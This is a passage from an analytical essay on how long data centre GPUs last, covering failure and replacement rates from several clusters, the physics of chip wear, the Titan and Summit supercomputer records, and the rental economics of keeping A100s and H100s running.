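Each of IBM's servers holds eight GPUs. The baseboard, the circuit board that carries all eight, was the main cause of the crashes, followed by NVLink and its switches. In most of these cases the vendor had to fix or replace the system. A faulty stick of ordinary server memory could also crash the machine, but IBM's own staff could replace it quickly.

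If IBM had lost one GPU in every crash, a crash rate of 2% of servers a month would mean losing 3% of its GPUs a year. If the vendor had instead taken away the whole board each time, 24% of the GPUs would have left the cluster in a year, although many of them might have been healthy. The 2% excludes GPU failures that didn't crash the server, which IBM lists separately. We can't calculate a replacement rate from these numbers without knowing what the vendor did with the boards. IBM kept about 10% of its servers in reserve, and refilled the reserve with both repaired and new machines.

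Another high figure comes from Modal, a cloud company that rents more than 20,000 GPUs from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In their post *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy*, Belotti and Chang (2025) describe how the company tests and monitors these GPUs. In *Keeping 20k GPUs healthy*, an online discussion of the post, Modal's figures come to one critical error about every 65 days for each A100 and every 50 days for each H100, or 5.6 and 7.3 a year.

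Modal defines a critical error as one that forces a restart of the program and a reset of the GPU. Most GPUs keep working afterwards. Delta's H100s had 7.5 critical errors per GPU-year, almost the same rate as Modal's, though the definition was somewhat different. Staff there replaced fewer than one in a hundred H100s per year. Modal also can't easily count replacements because it doesn't own the GPUs. When one goes bad, Modal can give up the machine, and the cloud provider decides what happens to the hardware.

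Maintenance tickets are a poor guide to how many accelerators are replaced. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) breaks down the tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs. Software accounted for 46% of them and the building or its environment for another 13%, which leaves 41% for hardware of every kind. Failed row remapping is the fault type in the study that comes closest to a replacement.

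### Failures in the first months

New clusters have the highest failure rates, so projecting those rates forward would overestimate how many accelerators need replacing. *SIGMA* reports 5.52 disruptions a day on Microsoft's early accelerators, but the affected servers were diagnosed, repaired and returned to service. If each disruption had destroyed an accelerator, a cluster of 1,600 would have lost them all in less than ten months.

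Repairs at first took 116 hours on average, and Microsoft later cut this to 12. If each disruption sent one server for repair, about 27 servers would have been out of service at any moment with the longer repair time, and about three with the shorter one. Slow repairs can therefore make a young cluster seem to be losing many more chips than it is.

*BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar start on a cluster of thousands of GPUs. The daily hardware failure rate was initially 2%, and the team reduced it to 0.1% by working on recurring problems such as memory errors and invalid numerical results. Even 0.1% a day adds up to more than 30% a year, far above any replacement rate that an operator has published, so most of these failures were probably repairable. But machines that had failed once were more likely to fail again, even after a repair, so the team kept them out of large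 training runs. These machines still count as installed and could do smaller jobs.

For current hardware, *GPU Useful Life*, an online collection of research notes, reports a claim by Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis that 15% of Blackwell GPUs go back to the manufacturer. It treats the returns as early defects that testing can screen out. As quoted there, the claim has no time period and doesn't distinguish between GPUs that the manufacturer scrapped and those it repaired. The claim is unverified because the numbers behind it haven't been published.

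It isn't implausible, though. The wiring problems that Patel and Nishball reported in GB200 racks persisted even after an extensive burn-in, a period of hard running meant to expose defects. They also found that the tools for diagnosing the wiring were inadequate, and urged NVIDIA to demand stricter tests before racks reach customers. This counts against the idea that screening catches all the early defects. Some returns may also have had more to do with the wiring than with the chips.

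It matters much whether 15% of GPUs fail once or every year. Suppose that 15% of a batch fails in the first months, nobody replaces those GPUs, and the rest then fail at Delta's combined rate of 0.45% a year. After five years, 83% of the batch would still work, compared with 44% if 15% failed every year. The buyer of a new GPU normally has a warranty, so early returns mostly reduce the number of chips that the manufacturer can sell to others.

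### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

Shilov's article is also the source of the much-repeated claim that data centre GPUs at cloud companies run at 60% to 70% utilization and typically survive one to two years at that level, or three at most. Tom's Hardware got the claim from an investor who posts as @techfund and who was quoting a person described as a principal generative AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company.

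Nobody has publicly identified the architect. Shilov couldn't verify the name and warned readers that the claim was not fully trustworthy, but found it reasonable because a modern GPU turns 700 watts or more into heat. TrendForce, a market research firm, then reported the claim together with the 9% and 27% figures. Repetition has made the claim look better supported than it is, because every report of it relies on the same unnamed person, who didn't say how many GPUs were involved or what counted as a failure.

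The data from Delta are hard to reconcile with the claim. If half of all GPUs failed within two years, Delta would have had to replace more than 200 of its 448 A100s in 895 days, but it replaced four. Delta's 51% utilization is lower than 60% to 70%, but a gap that small is very unlikely to explain a fiftyfold difference.

In a 2026 blog post disputing the claim, Goedecke cites Google's statement that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at full utilization. Goedecke also quotes an anonymous commenter whose university cluster lasted six years with a failure rate below 20%, or less than about 4% a year. That comment is no easier to verify than the architect's. But the Delta count is public, and it shows that a typical life of one to two years isn't true of data centre GPUs in general. The architect may have meant how long a cloud company keeps a GPU on its most demanding work, which is a matter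 of economic life.

### Chips that compute wrongly without reporting it

The counts so far include only faults that somebody noticed, so they miss silent data corruption. An affected chip may have a permanent defect that justifies replacing it, but the chip keeps running and nobody knows about the defect.

Silent data corruption caused six of the 419 unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run, or 1.4%. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites that share and notes that Google reported such events every week or two while training its Gemini models. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 37 interruptions from corrupted or impossible numbers, or 5.7 per 1,000 GPU-years, and the team traced them to seven servers. If each of those servers had one defective GPU, the rate of defective GPUs was 1.1 per 1,000 GPU-years, or 0.11% a year. If Delta's staff missed such faults,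 including them at that rate would raise Delta's combined replacement rate by about a quarter.

The figures from Meta and Delta don't include data corruption that nobody detected. To study this kind of corruption, Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data centre GPU while it ran 63 small test programs. They left out faults in the memory itself, which error correction protects. Some defects had no effect on the result. The others led to about 28,000 cases in which the program hung or the chip detected an error, and 25,000 in which the output was wrong without any warning, which is nearly half of the cases where a defect had an effect.

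Operators often look for silent corruption by checking for infinite values or results that aren't numbers. In the simulation, these made up only 1% of the corrupted values. About half were zeros, and nearly all the rest were ordinary-looking but wrong numbers.

Meta may have found more than one in a hundred of its defective GPUs. Each silent case in the simulation corrupted about 24,000 values on average, so a defect that mostly produces plausible numbers can still be detected when it produces an impossible one. In training, a single impossible number can also spread quickly through the whole calculation, where it is easy to see. The simulation suggests that some defective chips escape this check, but it gives no basis for estimating how many are in service.

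Running every calculation on two chips and comparing the results is more reliable, but it doubles the cost, so operators depend mostly on occasional tests. At IBM, Gershon and colleagues found that corrupted GPU memory could go unnoticed until the model's error rate rose during training. NVIDIA's diagnostic software missed the problem at its two quicker levels and detected it only at the third. IBM runs that level only when no one is using the machine, because the test needs the GPU to itself. A defect of this kind can therefore remain undetected for longer on a busier GPU.

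## Do failures rise with age, heat and heavy use?

The Delta records that Cui and colleagues studied cover too short a period to show whether GPUs wear out. The best public evidence on older GPUs comes from two supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Titan and its successor, Summit. On Titan, the failure rate was about 80 times higher in the fourth year than at the start, and GPUs in the hottest positions failed soonest. On Summit, researchers found no rise in the failure rate over more than two years of records and no significant link to temperature. On both machines, failures were more common where GPUs worked harder.

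### How chips and boards wear out

In the finest wires of a chip, the current is dense enough to push metal atoms along with it. Over the years this process, called electromigration, opens gaps that raise the wire's resistance and can eventually break it. In Black's equation, the usual formula for electromigration, doubling the current density shortens a wire's life by a factor of roughly two to four.

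Transistors age too. *Chip Failures, GPU-Weighted*, an anonymous primer, explains that when a transistor switches, high-energy electrons damage its very thin insulating layer. Steady voltage and heat also trap electric charge in the layer. Both effects gradually slow the transistor. Designers allow for some slowing, so the chip keeps working until that margin runs out. Under constant voltage, defects can also build up in the layer until they form a conducting path through it, and the transistor stops working.

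Solder and packaging wear out differently, because the size and number of temperature swings matter more than the average temperature. Silicon, solder and circuit board expand by different amounts as they warm up, so every cycle of heating and cooling strains the joints between them, and cracks slowly grow. In the standard formula for this kind of fatigue, with an exponent of 2, halving the temperature swing lets a joint survive four times as many cycles. A GPU that runs hot all year may therefore put less strain on its solder than a cooler one that keeps stopping and starting.

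### What a rise of 10°C does

For wear that heat speeds up, engineers use the Arrhenius relation, which originally described chemical reactions. The speed of the process is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin) and E is the activation energy, the energy barrier that atoms or electrons must overcome. If the temperature rises from T₁ to T₂, the process speeds up by a factor of

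A = e^((E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)).

Suppose a chip warms from 60°C to 70°C, or from 333.15 to 343.15 kelvin, and the activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption when nobody knows the exact mechanism. Then

A = e^(8,123 × 0.0000875) = e^0.711 ≈ 2.0.

This is the source of the popular rule that the failure rate of electronics doubles with every extra 10°C. The actual factor depends heavily on the activation energy. It is 1.4 at 0.3 electronvolts and 2.8 at 1.0.

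Even if wear speeds up by a factor of exactly two, the failure rate doubles only if the hazard is constant. If the hazard rises with age, the failure rate more than doubles, because GPUs also reach the ages of high hazard sooner. The imaginary fleet in the first section had a Weibull shape of 4 and a time scale of eight years. If it wears twice as fast, the time scale drops to four years, and the share of GPUs still working after five years falls from 86% to 9%. The hazard at any given age is 16 times as high.

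The Arrhenius relation doesn't cover factory defects, bits flipped by radiation or cracks caused by temperature swings. A count of all failures in a data centre includes these along with heat-driven wear, so it can rise much less with temperature than the relation suggests, or not at all.

### Titan's fourth year

Titan ran from 2012 to 2019 with 18,688 air-cooled NVIDIA K20X GPUs, one in each node (server). To pass acceptance, it had to complete 95% of the jobs in a 14-day stress test, but HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification* reports that it completed only 92% to 93%. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that Oak Ridge had to rework the GPUs three times over Titan's life. Two of these reworks dealt with the mechanical assembly, and the solder faults may have been the reason for one of them.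 The third, which is the best documented, dealt with the circuit boards.

Between the early problems and the board failures, Titan was more reliable than its operators had expected, with one failure every seven days instead of the projected one every 24 hours (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018, *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan*). That is 0.28% of the GPUs per year, or a mean time between failures of about 358 years per GPU, although thousands of these GPUs later failed within seven years.

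Failures on Titan began to rise in July 2015. Double-bit memory errors stopped 58 jobs in all of 2015 and 47 in the first two months of 2016. At the worst point, three and a half years after entering service, Titan was losing an average of 12 nodes a day, a rate that would have disabled nearly a quarter of its nodes in a year.

The number of stopped jobs rose faster than the number of failing GPUs. A healthy GPU can have an occasional double-bit error, so staff removed a GPU only after several errors, and a failing one could stop several jobs before then. Staff later realized that a sharp increase in these errors on one node meant the GPU was failing.

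In late 2016, investigators traced the problem to a manufacturing fault on the card that carried the GPU, not in the GPU chip itself. The cause was silver sulfide corrosion of a resistor, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary of *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*. Sulfur compounds, usually from the air, react with silver inside the resistor to form a material that conducts electricity poorly. Staff couldn't easily repair a resistor on the card, so they had to replace the whole module.

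Titan is the best-documented case of GPUs failing with age. The part that aged was a tiny component next to the processor, and none of the wear processes described above caused the failures. Titan is therefore good evidence that an accelerator can wear out in its fourth year, but we can infer little from it about how long the silicon lasts.

### How long GPUs survived in each position

The most detailed analysis is *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023), which covers 19,319 GPUs that Oak Ridge installed before 2016. Of these, 1,127 lost their connection to the rest of the server and 3,093 had a double-bit memory error, for a total of 4,220 failures, or 22%. Both were typical signs of a failing resistor and often led to a replacement. The connection failures and an early cluster of the memory errors both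 peaked at an age of about 3.5 years.

The 22% is lower than the share that would have failed if Oak Ridge had left every GPU in place. By July 2017 the laboratory had replaced about 9,500 GPUs. Even if these included all 4,220 failed GPUs, more than 5,000 had neither kind of failure on record. Statisticians therefore treat the lifetimes of those 5,000 or more GPUs as censored.

A GPU's chance of failing depended a lot on its position. Titan's 200 cabinets each held three stacked cages, and each cage had eight slots of four nodes. Cold air entered at the bottom and warmed as it rose, so the top cage was the hottest.

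Min and colleagues fitted a Weibull curve to the connection failures and a mixture of two Weibull curves to the memory errors. With their published coefficients, the share of GPUs that survive to age t, in years, is approximately

S(t) = e^(−(t/a)^5) × (0.59 × e^(−(t/b)^7.1) + 0.41).

The first factor covers lost connections. The second covers memory errors, which in this model strike 59% of GPUs within a fairly narrow range of ages and almost never strike the rest during the machine's life. The values of a and b depend on the position. For the worst position in the top cage, a is 5.10 years and b is 3.65 years. The survival rate there after four years is

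0.743 × (0.59 × 0.147 + 0.41) ≈ 37%.

The table applies the same calculation to the longest-lived and shortest-lived node in each cage, for an average slot and cabinet.

| Position | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom cage, best node | over 99% | 99% | 98% | 93% |
| Bottom cage, worst node | 99% | 97% | 88% | 68% |
| Middle cage, best node | 99% | 95% | 81% | 54% |
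| Middle cage, worst node | 95% | 76% | 40% | 23% |
| Top cage, best node | 96% | 79% | 44% | 25% |
| Top cage, worst node | 81% | 37% | 16% | 4% |

On average across the six rows, about a fifth of the GPUs fail within four years. This fits the recorded 22%, because Oak Ridge replaced so many GPUs at around that age. By six years, more than half would have failed. The five-year and six-year figures for the upper cages are the least certain, because few of the original GPUs were still in those cages by then.

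Goedecke gives similar values for the bottom cage, based on the survival plot in the 2020 study. He puts survival at over 95% after three years, and after six years at over 90% in the best nodes and over 60% in the worst. He uses only the bottom cage because he thinks the others show the effect of poor cooling rather than the lifespan of a GPU. That is a fair way to estimate how long GPUs can last with good cooling, but two thirds of Titan's GPUs were in the other two cages, and an operator estimating how many GPUs to replace has to count those too.

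GPUs in the bottom cage lasted 1.95 times as long as those in the top cage before losing their connection, and 1.77 times as long before a memory error. If the activation energy is 0.7 electronvolts, a temperature difference of eight or nine degrees would be enough to produce these gaps. This is only a plausibility check, because the true activation energy of the corrosion may be quite different.

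The conclusion about cages doesn't depend on the Weibull curves. Min, Wang and Chen (2026), in *SSH-Net*, trained a neural network on the same data without assuming that the failures follow any particular distribution. The top cage again had the highest risk and the bottom cage the lowest. GPUs also lasted longer in cabinets towards one side of the room, and Min and colleagues suggest that cabinets near the wall on the other side shed heat less easily.

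In both accounts, nodes 2 and 3 of each group of four outlasted nodes 0 and 1. Goedecke places the longer-lived pair lower down, nearer the cold air, but Min and colleagues place it higher up. If Min and colleagues are right, height alone can't explain the difference, because the longer-lived pair should have been warmer.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory also reports a strong correlation between failures and use on Titan, which job scheduling could explain. Across the columns of cabinets, failures form a clearer pattern when the columns are ordered by network connection than by position on the floor. The job scheduler assigned nodes roughly in network order, and those near the front of its list got the most hours of work. But a busy GPU is also a hot one, so we can't tell from the Titan data how much harm heavy use does apart from the heat it creates.

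### Replacing half of a supercomputer

By early 2017, Oak Ridge had replaced roughly 8,500 of Titan's 18,688 GPUs. It couldn't replace them all because NVIDIA no longer made the K20X and hadn't allowed in its failure models for the number of parts such a defect would require. The total reached 9,500 by July only because a significant number of extra GPUs could be found or made.

The laboratory had too few parts to replace every GPU, so it had to choose which ones to replace. NVIDIA built a model that predicted failures from a GPU's age, its location in the room and its exposure to heat. Heat was the main factor. At the peak of the problem, the model had flagged more than 90% of the GPUs that failed. Its accuracy dropped later, as the GPUs most obviously at risk were replaced.

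The replacements stabilized the number of nodes lost per day, but the largest jobs still failed more often than in the past. Staff had put new GPUs wherever an old one was at risk, which scattered the new ones across the machine and gave any large job a random mix of old and new. Zimmer and colleagues illustrate the effect by assuming one failure a day among the 9,500 new GPUs and five a day among the 9,188 old ones, then calculating how long a 4,000-node job would run between failures. The last column of the table adds the chance that such a job runs for 24 hours without a failure.

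| New GPUs in the job | Old GPUs in the job | Mean time between failures | Chance of 24 hours without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 11.0 hours | 11% |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 13.8 hours | 18% |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 18.5 hours | 27% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 27.9 hours | 42% |
| 4,000 | 0 | 57.0 hours | 66% |

Replacing half of a job's GPUs only raises its chance of finishing from 11% to 27%, because the old ones still cause most of the failures. The same number of new GPUs helps much more if they all go to one job.

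The laboratory considered moving the GPUs to group the new ones into one reliable block, but decided against it, partly because old GPUs would have failed even sooner in hotter positions. Reserving the new GPUs for large jobs could have left nodes idle and made users wait longer. Instead, the team reordered the scheduler's list of nodes. It put nodes with new GPUs at the front, where the scheduler looked first for large jobs. Small jobs and jobs that didn't need a GPU got nodes from the back.

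In simulations, the new order gave large jobs about 200,000 more hours a week on reliable GPUs. Filling the list from both ends added another 100,000, for a total increase of 33%. Oak Ridge began using age-aware scheduling in July 2017, and for several months in a row most failures hit smaller jobs. Failures did less harm there, so the laboratory could keep using thousands of unreliable GPUs that it couldn't replace, even though the method didn't make any of them last longer.

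Very few of the GPUs installed from 2016 onwards had failed by the time Titan shut down in summer 2019. This suggests the new boards were better but doesn't prove it, because those installed in early 2017 were only about two and a half years old by then, and the original GPUs had also been reliable at that age.

### Summit's steady error counts

Summit, which replaced Titan, ran from 2018 to 2024 with about 27,700 water-cooled NVIDIA V100 GPUs. *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale* (Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, 2024) reports double-bit memory errors on 112 of Summit's 27,756 GPUs, or 0.4%. Its records cover only January 2020 to May 2022, some 66,000 GPU-years, which gives a rate of 0.17% a year. The 0.4% is sometimes given as the share of GPUs that ever had such an error, but the share over Summit's whole life must be at least as high and is probably higher.

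Those 112 GPUs had 295 errors, and one of them had about 31. Among the 33 GPUs with more than one error, the median gap between errors was 20 hours. Staff took 11 of these 33 out of service. That count leaves out GPUs with other faults, so it can't be used as Summit's replacement rate.

Summit's monthly number of double-bit errors stayed about the same throughout. By May 2022 it was about four years old, past the age at which Titan's failures peaked. Its rate of 4.5 double-bit errors per 1,000 GPU-years wasn't unusually low. On Titan in 2015, such errors stopped 3.1 jobs per 1,000 GPU-years. The comparison is inexact because one figure counts errors and the other counts stopped jobs, and because Summit's V100 has more than twice as much memory as Titan's K20X. Still, the figures suggest that Summit differed from Titan mainly in having no late wave of failures.

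Failed attempts to retire a faulty page of memory rose sharply on Summit in September 2021, but the researchers concluded that particular programs were responsible, not worn-out memory. Of the 35,791 failures in the whole period, 35,554 date from that month or later. The rise came shortly after an update to the operating system. Ten combinations of project and user accounted for 97% of the failures, and 97% occurred on GPUs with no double-bit errors. A plot of total errors alone would have made the GPUs appear to be wearing out in their fourth year.

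Oles and colleagues found no significant link between double-bit errors and high temperatures on Summit, even though some GPUs occasionally reached 80°C to 90°C. This is consistent with the findings from Titan, where heat sped up the corrosion of a faulty part that Summit didn't have. Water cooling also kept Summit's GPUs at more similar temperatures, which makes any effect of temperature harder to detect. In a test with heavy matrix multiplication, *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) measured temperatures between 40°C and 62°C across the machine.

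Hard use may have contributed to the errors. They were more common on GPUs with heavier long-term use, and they tended to follow large power swings that came close to the chip's limit. Most of the error-prone programs could use mixed precision, which combines short and long number formats and is standard in AI training. These findings are less certain than the steady monthly counts, because the team tested many factors on only 112 affected GPUs. The researchers also think some GPUs left the factory with weaker memory than others.

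Summit's records contain little information about years five and six. Goedecke found no evidence that Oak Ridge had to buy another 27,000 GPUs before it shut the machine down. That makes a mass replacement like Titan's unlikely, but Oak Ridge could have lost several percent of Summit's GPUs without the public hearing of it.

### What carries over to 700-watt chips

A K20X was rated at 235 watts and a V100 at about 300. An H100 can draw 700 watts, and newer accelerators draw more. The chips, packages and cooling have all changed, so the old results can't simply be scaled up.

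Liquid cooling should largely eliminate differences between cages like Titan's, because it can supply each server with coolant at nearly the same temperature. It can also keep powerful chips cool. Delta's liquid-cooled H100s averaged 37°C. With an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts, heat-driven wear is about six times slower at that temperature than at 60°C. But those H100s were busy less than half the time, and an average can hide hot spots in the processor or its memory. Many other H100s are air-cooled, as is the newer DGX B300 server.

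Liquid cooling gives less protection against a defect like Titan's. Even in a GB200 rack, air still cools the smaller components, and sulfur in that air can corrode them, although makers can choose sulfur-resistant resistors and operators can filter the air. A future defect could just as well be in a connector, a pump seal or a power supply.

The higher power also creates more strain. A chip that runs at about one volt needs around 700 amps to draw 700 watts, and all of that current passes through its solder joints and wiring. Designers spread the current over more connections, so each one doesn't necessarily carry more than before. The packages are also larger, so they have more joints that can crack as the materials expand.

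Large training jobs add temperature swings, because all the GPUs cool down together when the job stops. Meta's Llama 3 job stopped 466 times in 54 days. At that rate, each GPU would cool and reheat more than 3,000 times a year. Errors on Summit were linked to power swings, which is a reason to take these temperature swings seriously, but nobody has published evidence that they shorten the life of an H100.

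The most useful lesson from Titan is that a hidden defect can affect thousands of accelerators at about the same age, because those of one model share a design and often suppliers. By then the manufacturer may have moved on to another product. According to Goedecke, NVIDIA made the A100 only from 2020 to 2024. If A100s made in 2021 had a defect that took four years to appear, it would have shown up in 2025, after production had ended.

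A low failure rate in the first years doesn't rule out a later rise. Titan's early failures came to 0.28% of its GPUs a year, lower than Delta's replacement rate of about 0.45%, yet Oak Ridge later had to replace half of Titan's GPUs. Summit's GPUs, however, showed no sign of wear after four years.

No operator appears to have published a survival curve for H100-class accelerators beyond their early life. The first H100s reached customers in late 2022, so the oldest are only about four years old. To draw a curve like Titan's, researchers would need to know each GPU's serial number, position, installation date and removal date, and whether it was still working when staff removed it. Oak Ridge released such data for more than 30,000 GPUs. Cloud companies probably hold similar records for far larger fleets, but they haven't made them public.

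## When does a working accelerator stop being worth running?

For an owner with spare electricity and floor space, an accelerator is worth running as long as it earns more per hour than it costs in cash to run. The purchase price doesn't matter, because switching the chip off won't bring the money back, so a chip that was a bad investment can still be worth running.

If power or space is short, an old chip takes up room that a new one could use, so it has to pass a second and harder test. For each kilowatt it needs, it must earn at least as much as a new chip would in its place, after subtracting the new chip's price:

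(r₀ − c₀)/p₀ ≥ (r₁ − c₁ − k)/p₁

Here r is revenue per hour, c is cash cost per hour and p is power in kilowatts. The subscript is 0 for the old chip and 1 for the new one. The last term, k, is the new chip's price, including interest, spread over the hours the owner expects to use it. If the owner can sell the old chip, the proceeds reduce k.

### With power to spare

Electricity is a small part of what an accelerator earns. Epoch AI estimates the running cost of AI data centres from a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, an average load of 71% of capacity and 14% extra power for cooling and other building equipment. Each kilowatt of server capacity then costs

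0.0834 × 0.71 × 1.14 ≈ $0.068 an hour.

NVIDIA rates its eight-GPU A100 server at up to 6.5 kilowatts and the H100 version at up to 10.2. For the newer GB300, Data Gravity's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* (2026) gives 132 to 140 kilowatts for a rack of 72 GPUs, or about 1.9 kilowatts per GPU.

The costs of space, staff and repairs vary more between operators. The table below assumes a deliberately high 50 cents an hour per kilowatt for all cash costs. For comparison, the cloud company IREN spends $14 million to $16 million per megawatt on a data centre, according to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an analysis of companies' financial disclosures. Spread over 15 years, that is about 11 cents an hour per kilowatt before interest.

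The A100 and H100 rents are the rental company Massed Compute's list prices for 8 October 2026, taken from *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026). The GB300 rent is converted from the $20 million per megawatt-year that IREN reports as the minimum for its recent three-year contracts.

| Per GPU | A100 | H100 | GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server power | 0.81 kW | 1.28 kW | 1.9 kW |
| Electricity per hour | $0.05 | $0.09 | $0.13 |
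| All cash costs per hour (assumed) | $0.41 | $0.64 | $0.95 |
| Rent per hour | $1.38 | $2.73 | $4.30 |
| Left over per hour | $0.97 | $2.09 | $3.35 |

All three chips pass the test easily. Rent could fall by 70% for the A100 and 77% for the H100 before either failed. An A100 would break even if customers rented it for only 30% of the hours in a year. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, a September 2026 paper from Ornn, a company that tracks computing prices, found that customers were using 90% of the A100s on offer from the on-demand providers Ornn follows.

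### What H100s have rented for

Short-term H100 rentals once cost more than $8 an hour, and people often cite the drop since then as evidence that chips have short lives. But one-year contracts seem never to have cost nearly as much, judging by the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The composite index in the table combines prices from large clouds, smaller GPU clouds and marketplaces.

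| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | $4.44 | $2.15–2.45 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $3.60 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

From the first half of 2023 to October 2025, the middle of the one-year range fell by 44%, to $1.70. It then rose by 38% in five months, to $2.35. The composite index showed none of this recovery. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that clouds rarely change their posted on-demand prices, so a shortage first appears as sold-out capacity. By February 2026, on-demand H100s were sold out.

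Customers renewed H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed two or three years earlier, in some cases through 2028. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to drop as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived, but demand grew faster than supply, mainly because of AI agents and image and video generation. Memory prices also rose sharply, and server makers raised prices by even more. Some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result, which made the shortage worse.

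SemiAnalysis also arranges rentals between buyers and sellers, so it isn't a disinterested observer. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) also reports a rise, but a smaller one, and cites Chinese industry sources who described the 40% figure as somewhat exaggerated.

Rental prices held up into the autumn. CoreWeave told investors that its prices had risen by about 25% across its GPU types in July. In mid-October an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53, so estimating an H100's earnings from advertised prices would overstate them by more than a quarter.

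In late November, however, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden oversupply. If rents keep falling, the one-year contracts that owners signed in the spring may turn out to have been priced near the peak. But an H100 would fail the first test only if its rent dropped from $2.74 to about 64 cents.

### Year by year: an H100 bought in 2023

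Suppose a company buys an H100 for $40,000 in mid-2023. That is the top of the retail range of $25,000 to $40,000 that Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* gives for mid-2024 to early 2026. The company rents the chip out on one-year contracts, renewing each July at the middle of SemiAnalysis' range. The fourth year's rate is based on the April 2026 range of $2.10 to $2.70 an hour. The customer pays for every hour, and cash costs stay at 64 cents an hour.

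| Year from July | Rent per hour | Revenue | Cash costs | Cash left | Total after purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2.98 | $26,100 | $5,600 | $20,500 | −$19,500 |
| 2024 | $2.30 | $20,100 | $5,600 | $14,500 | −$5,000 |
| 2025 | $1.85 | $16,200 | $5,600 | $10,600 | +$5,600 |
| 2026 | $2.40 | $21,000 | $5,600 | $15,400 | +$21,000 |

The chip pays for itself after two and a half years, around the end of 2025. If the company's cost of capital is 9% a year, payback comes just after the end of the third year. The example leaves out the chip's share of server and network costs, which would delay payback further.

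The company would have kept the chip running even without the price rise of 2026. The chip's rent fell by about 21% a year between July 2023 and July 2025. At that rate, it would have reached 64 cents around the end of 2029, when the chip was six and a half years old. So even a steep, steady fall in rents doesn't by itself limit a chip's economic life to three years, as long as the owner has no better use for the electricity.

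### When power is the limit

The second test requires revenue per unit of power. A100s that rent for $1.38 an hour and need 0.81 kilowatts each earn about $14.9 million per megawatt-year if customers rent them all the time. H100s at $2.73 an hour earn about $18.8 million.

New chips can earn much more or much less than this, and contract length makes a large difference. The table uses rates that Cape Fear Advisors collected. IREN paid $29 million per megawatt for the GPU servers in its Microsoft project, or about $7.5 million a year if spread over five years at 9% interest. The last column subtracts that amount. The comparison leaves out running costs because they are roughly the same per kilowatt for old and new chips.

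| Contract for new capacity | Revenue per megawatt-year | After paying for the GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, three to six months | about $40m | about $32.5m |
| IREN, three years | over $20m | over $12.5m |
| NVIDIA with IREN, five years | $18.2m–18.7m | $10.7m–11.2m |
| Nscale, average | $13.45m | $6.0m |
| Microsoft with IREN, five years | $9.7m | $2.2m |

At these prices, new chips have to bring in more than $22.4 million per megawatt-year to displace an A100, and more than $26.3 million to displace an H100. The five-year contracts all bring in well below either amount. IREN is also discussing three-year deals at about $25 million, which would be enough to displace A100s but not H100s.

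Prices in CoreWeave's short contracts are well above both thresholds. They are arguably the fairest comparison, since the A100 and H100 rents above are also short-term prices. At $40 million per megawatt-year, the extra revenue would cover the price of the new GPUs in about 14 months if they replaced A100s and about 16 months if they replaced H100s. The decision therefore depends on how long the owner expects those prices to last, and an owner who expects a glut within a year would do better to keep the old chips.

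A long-term owner can also compare five-year rents with the five-year contracts in the table. Ornn puts the five-year rent at 80% of the one-month rent for the A100 and 60% for the H100. Using the figures above, that is about $11.9 million per megawatt-year for the A100 and $11.2 million for the H100. The A100 figure is still higher than every five-year contract in the table, and the H100 figure is level with the best one. These five-year rents are analysts' estimates, and nobody is obliged to rent at them.

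These figures are too imprecise to settle a close case. The contracts cover different chips, dates and customers, and CoreWeave doesn't disclose which measure of power its $40 million refers to. Two SpaceX contracts with the same exit terms differ in price per GPU-hour by more than a factor of two. The server ratings also leave out separate network switches and storage. SemiAnalysis counts about 48,000 GB300s in 100 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts each, which is a tenth more than each GPU's share of the rack's power. Adding a tenth to the power of the older chips would lower their revenue per megawatt by about 9%.

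The calculation also assumes that the new GPUs are worthless after five years. If the owner expects to use them for eight years, their yearly cost falls to $5.2 million and the thresholds drop by more than $2 million. So owners who expect their next chips to last a long time have more reason to retire their current ones.

Finally, the data center has to be able to support the new chip. A GB300 rack draws ten times as much power as a conventional rack, needs liquid cooling and has a shipping weight of nearly 4,000 pounds. A hall built for air-cooled A100s can't take such racks without expensive changes, and the cost of those changes belongs in k as well.

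### The argument from Princeton

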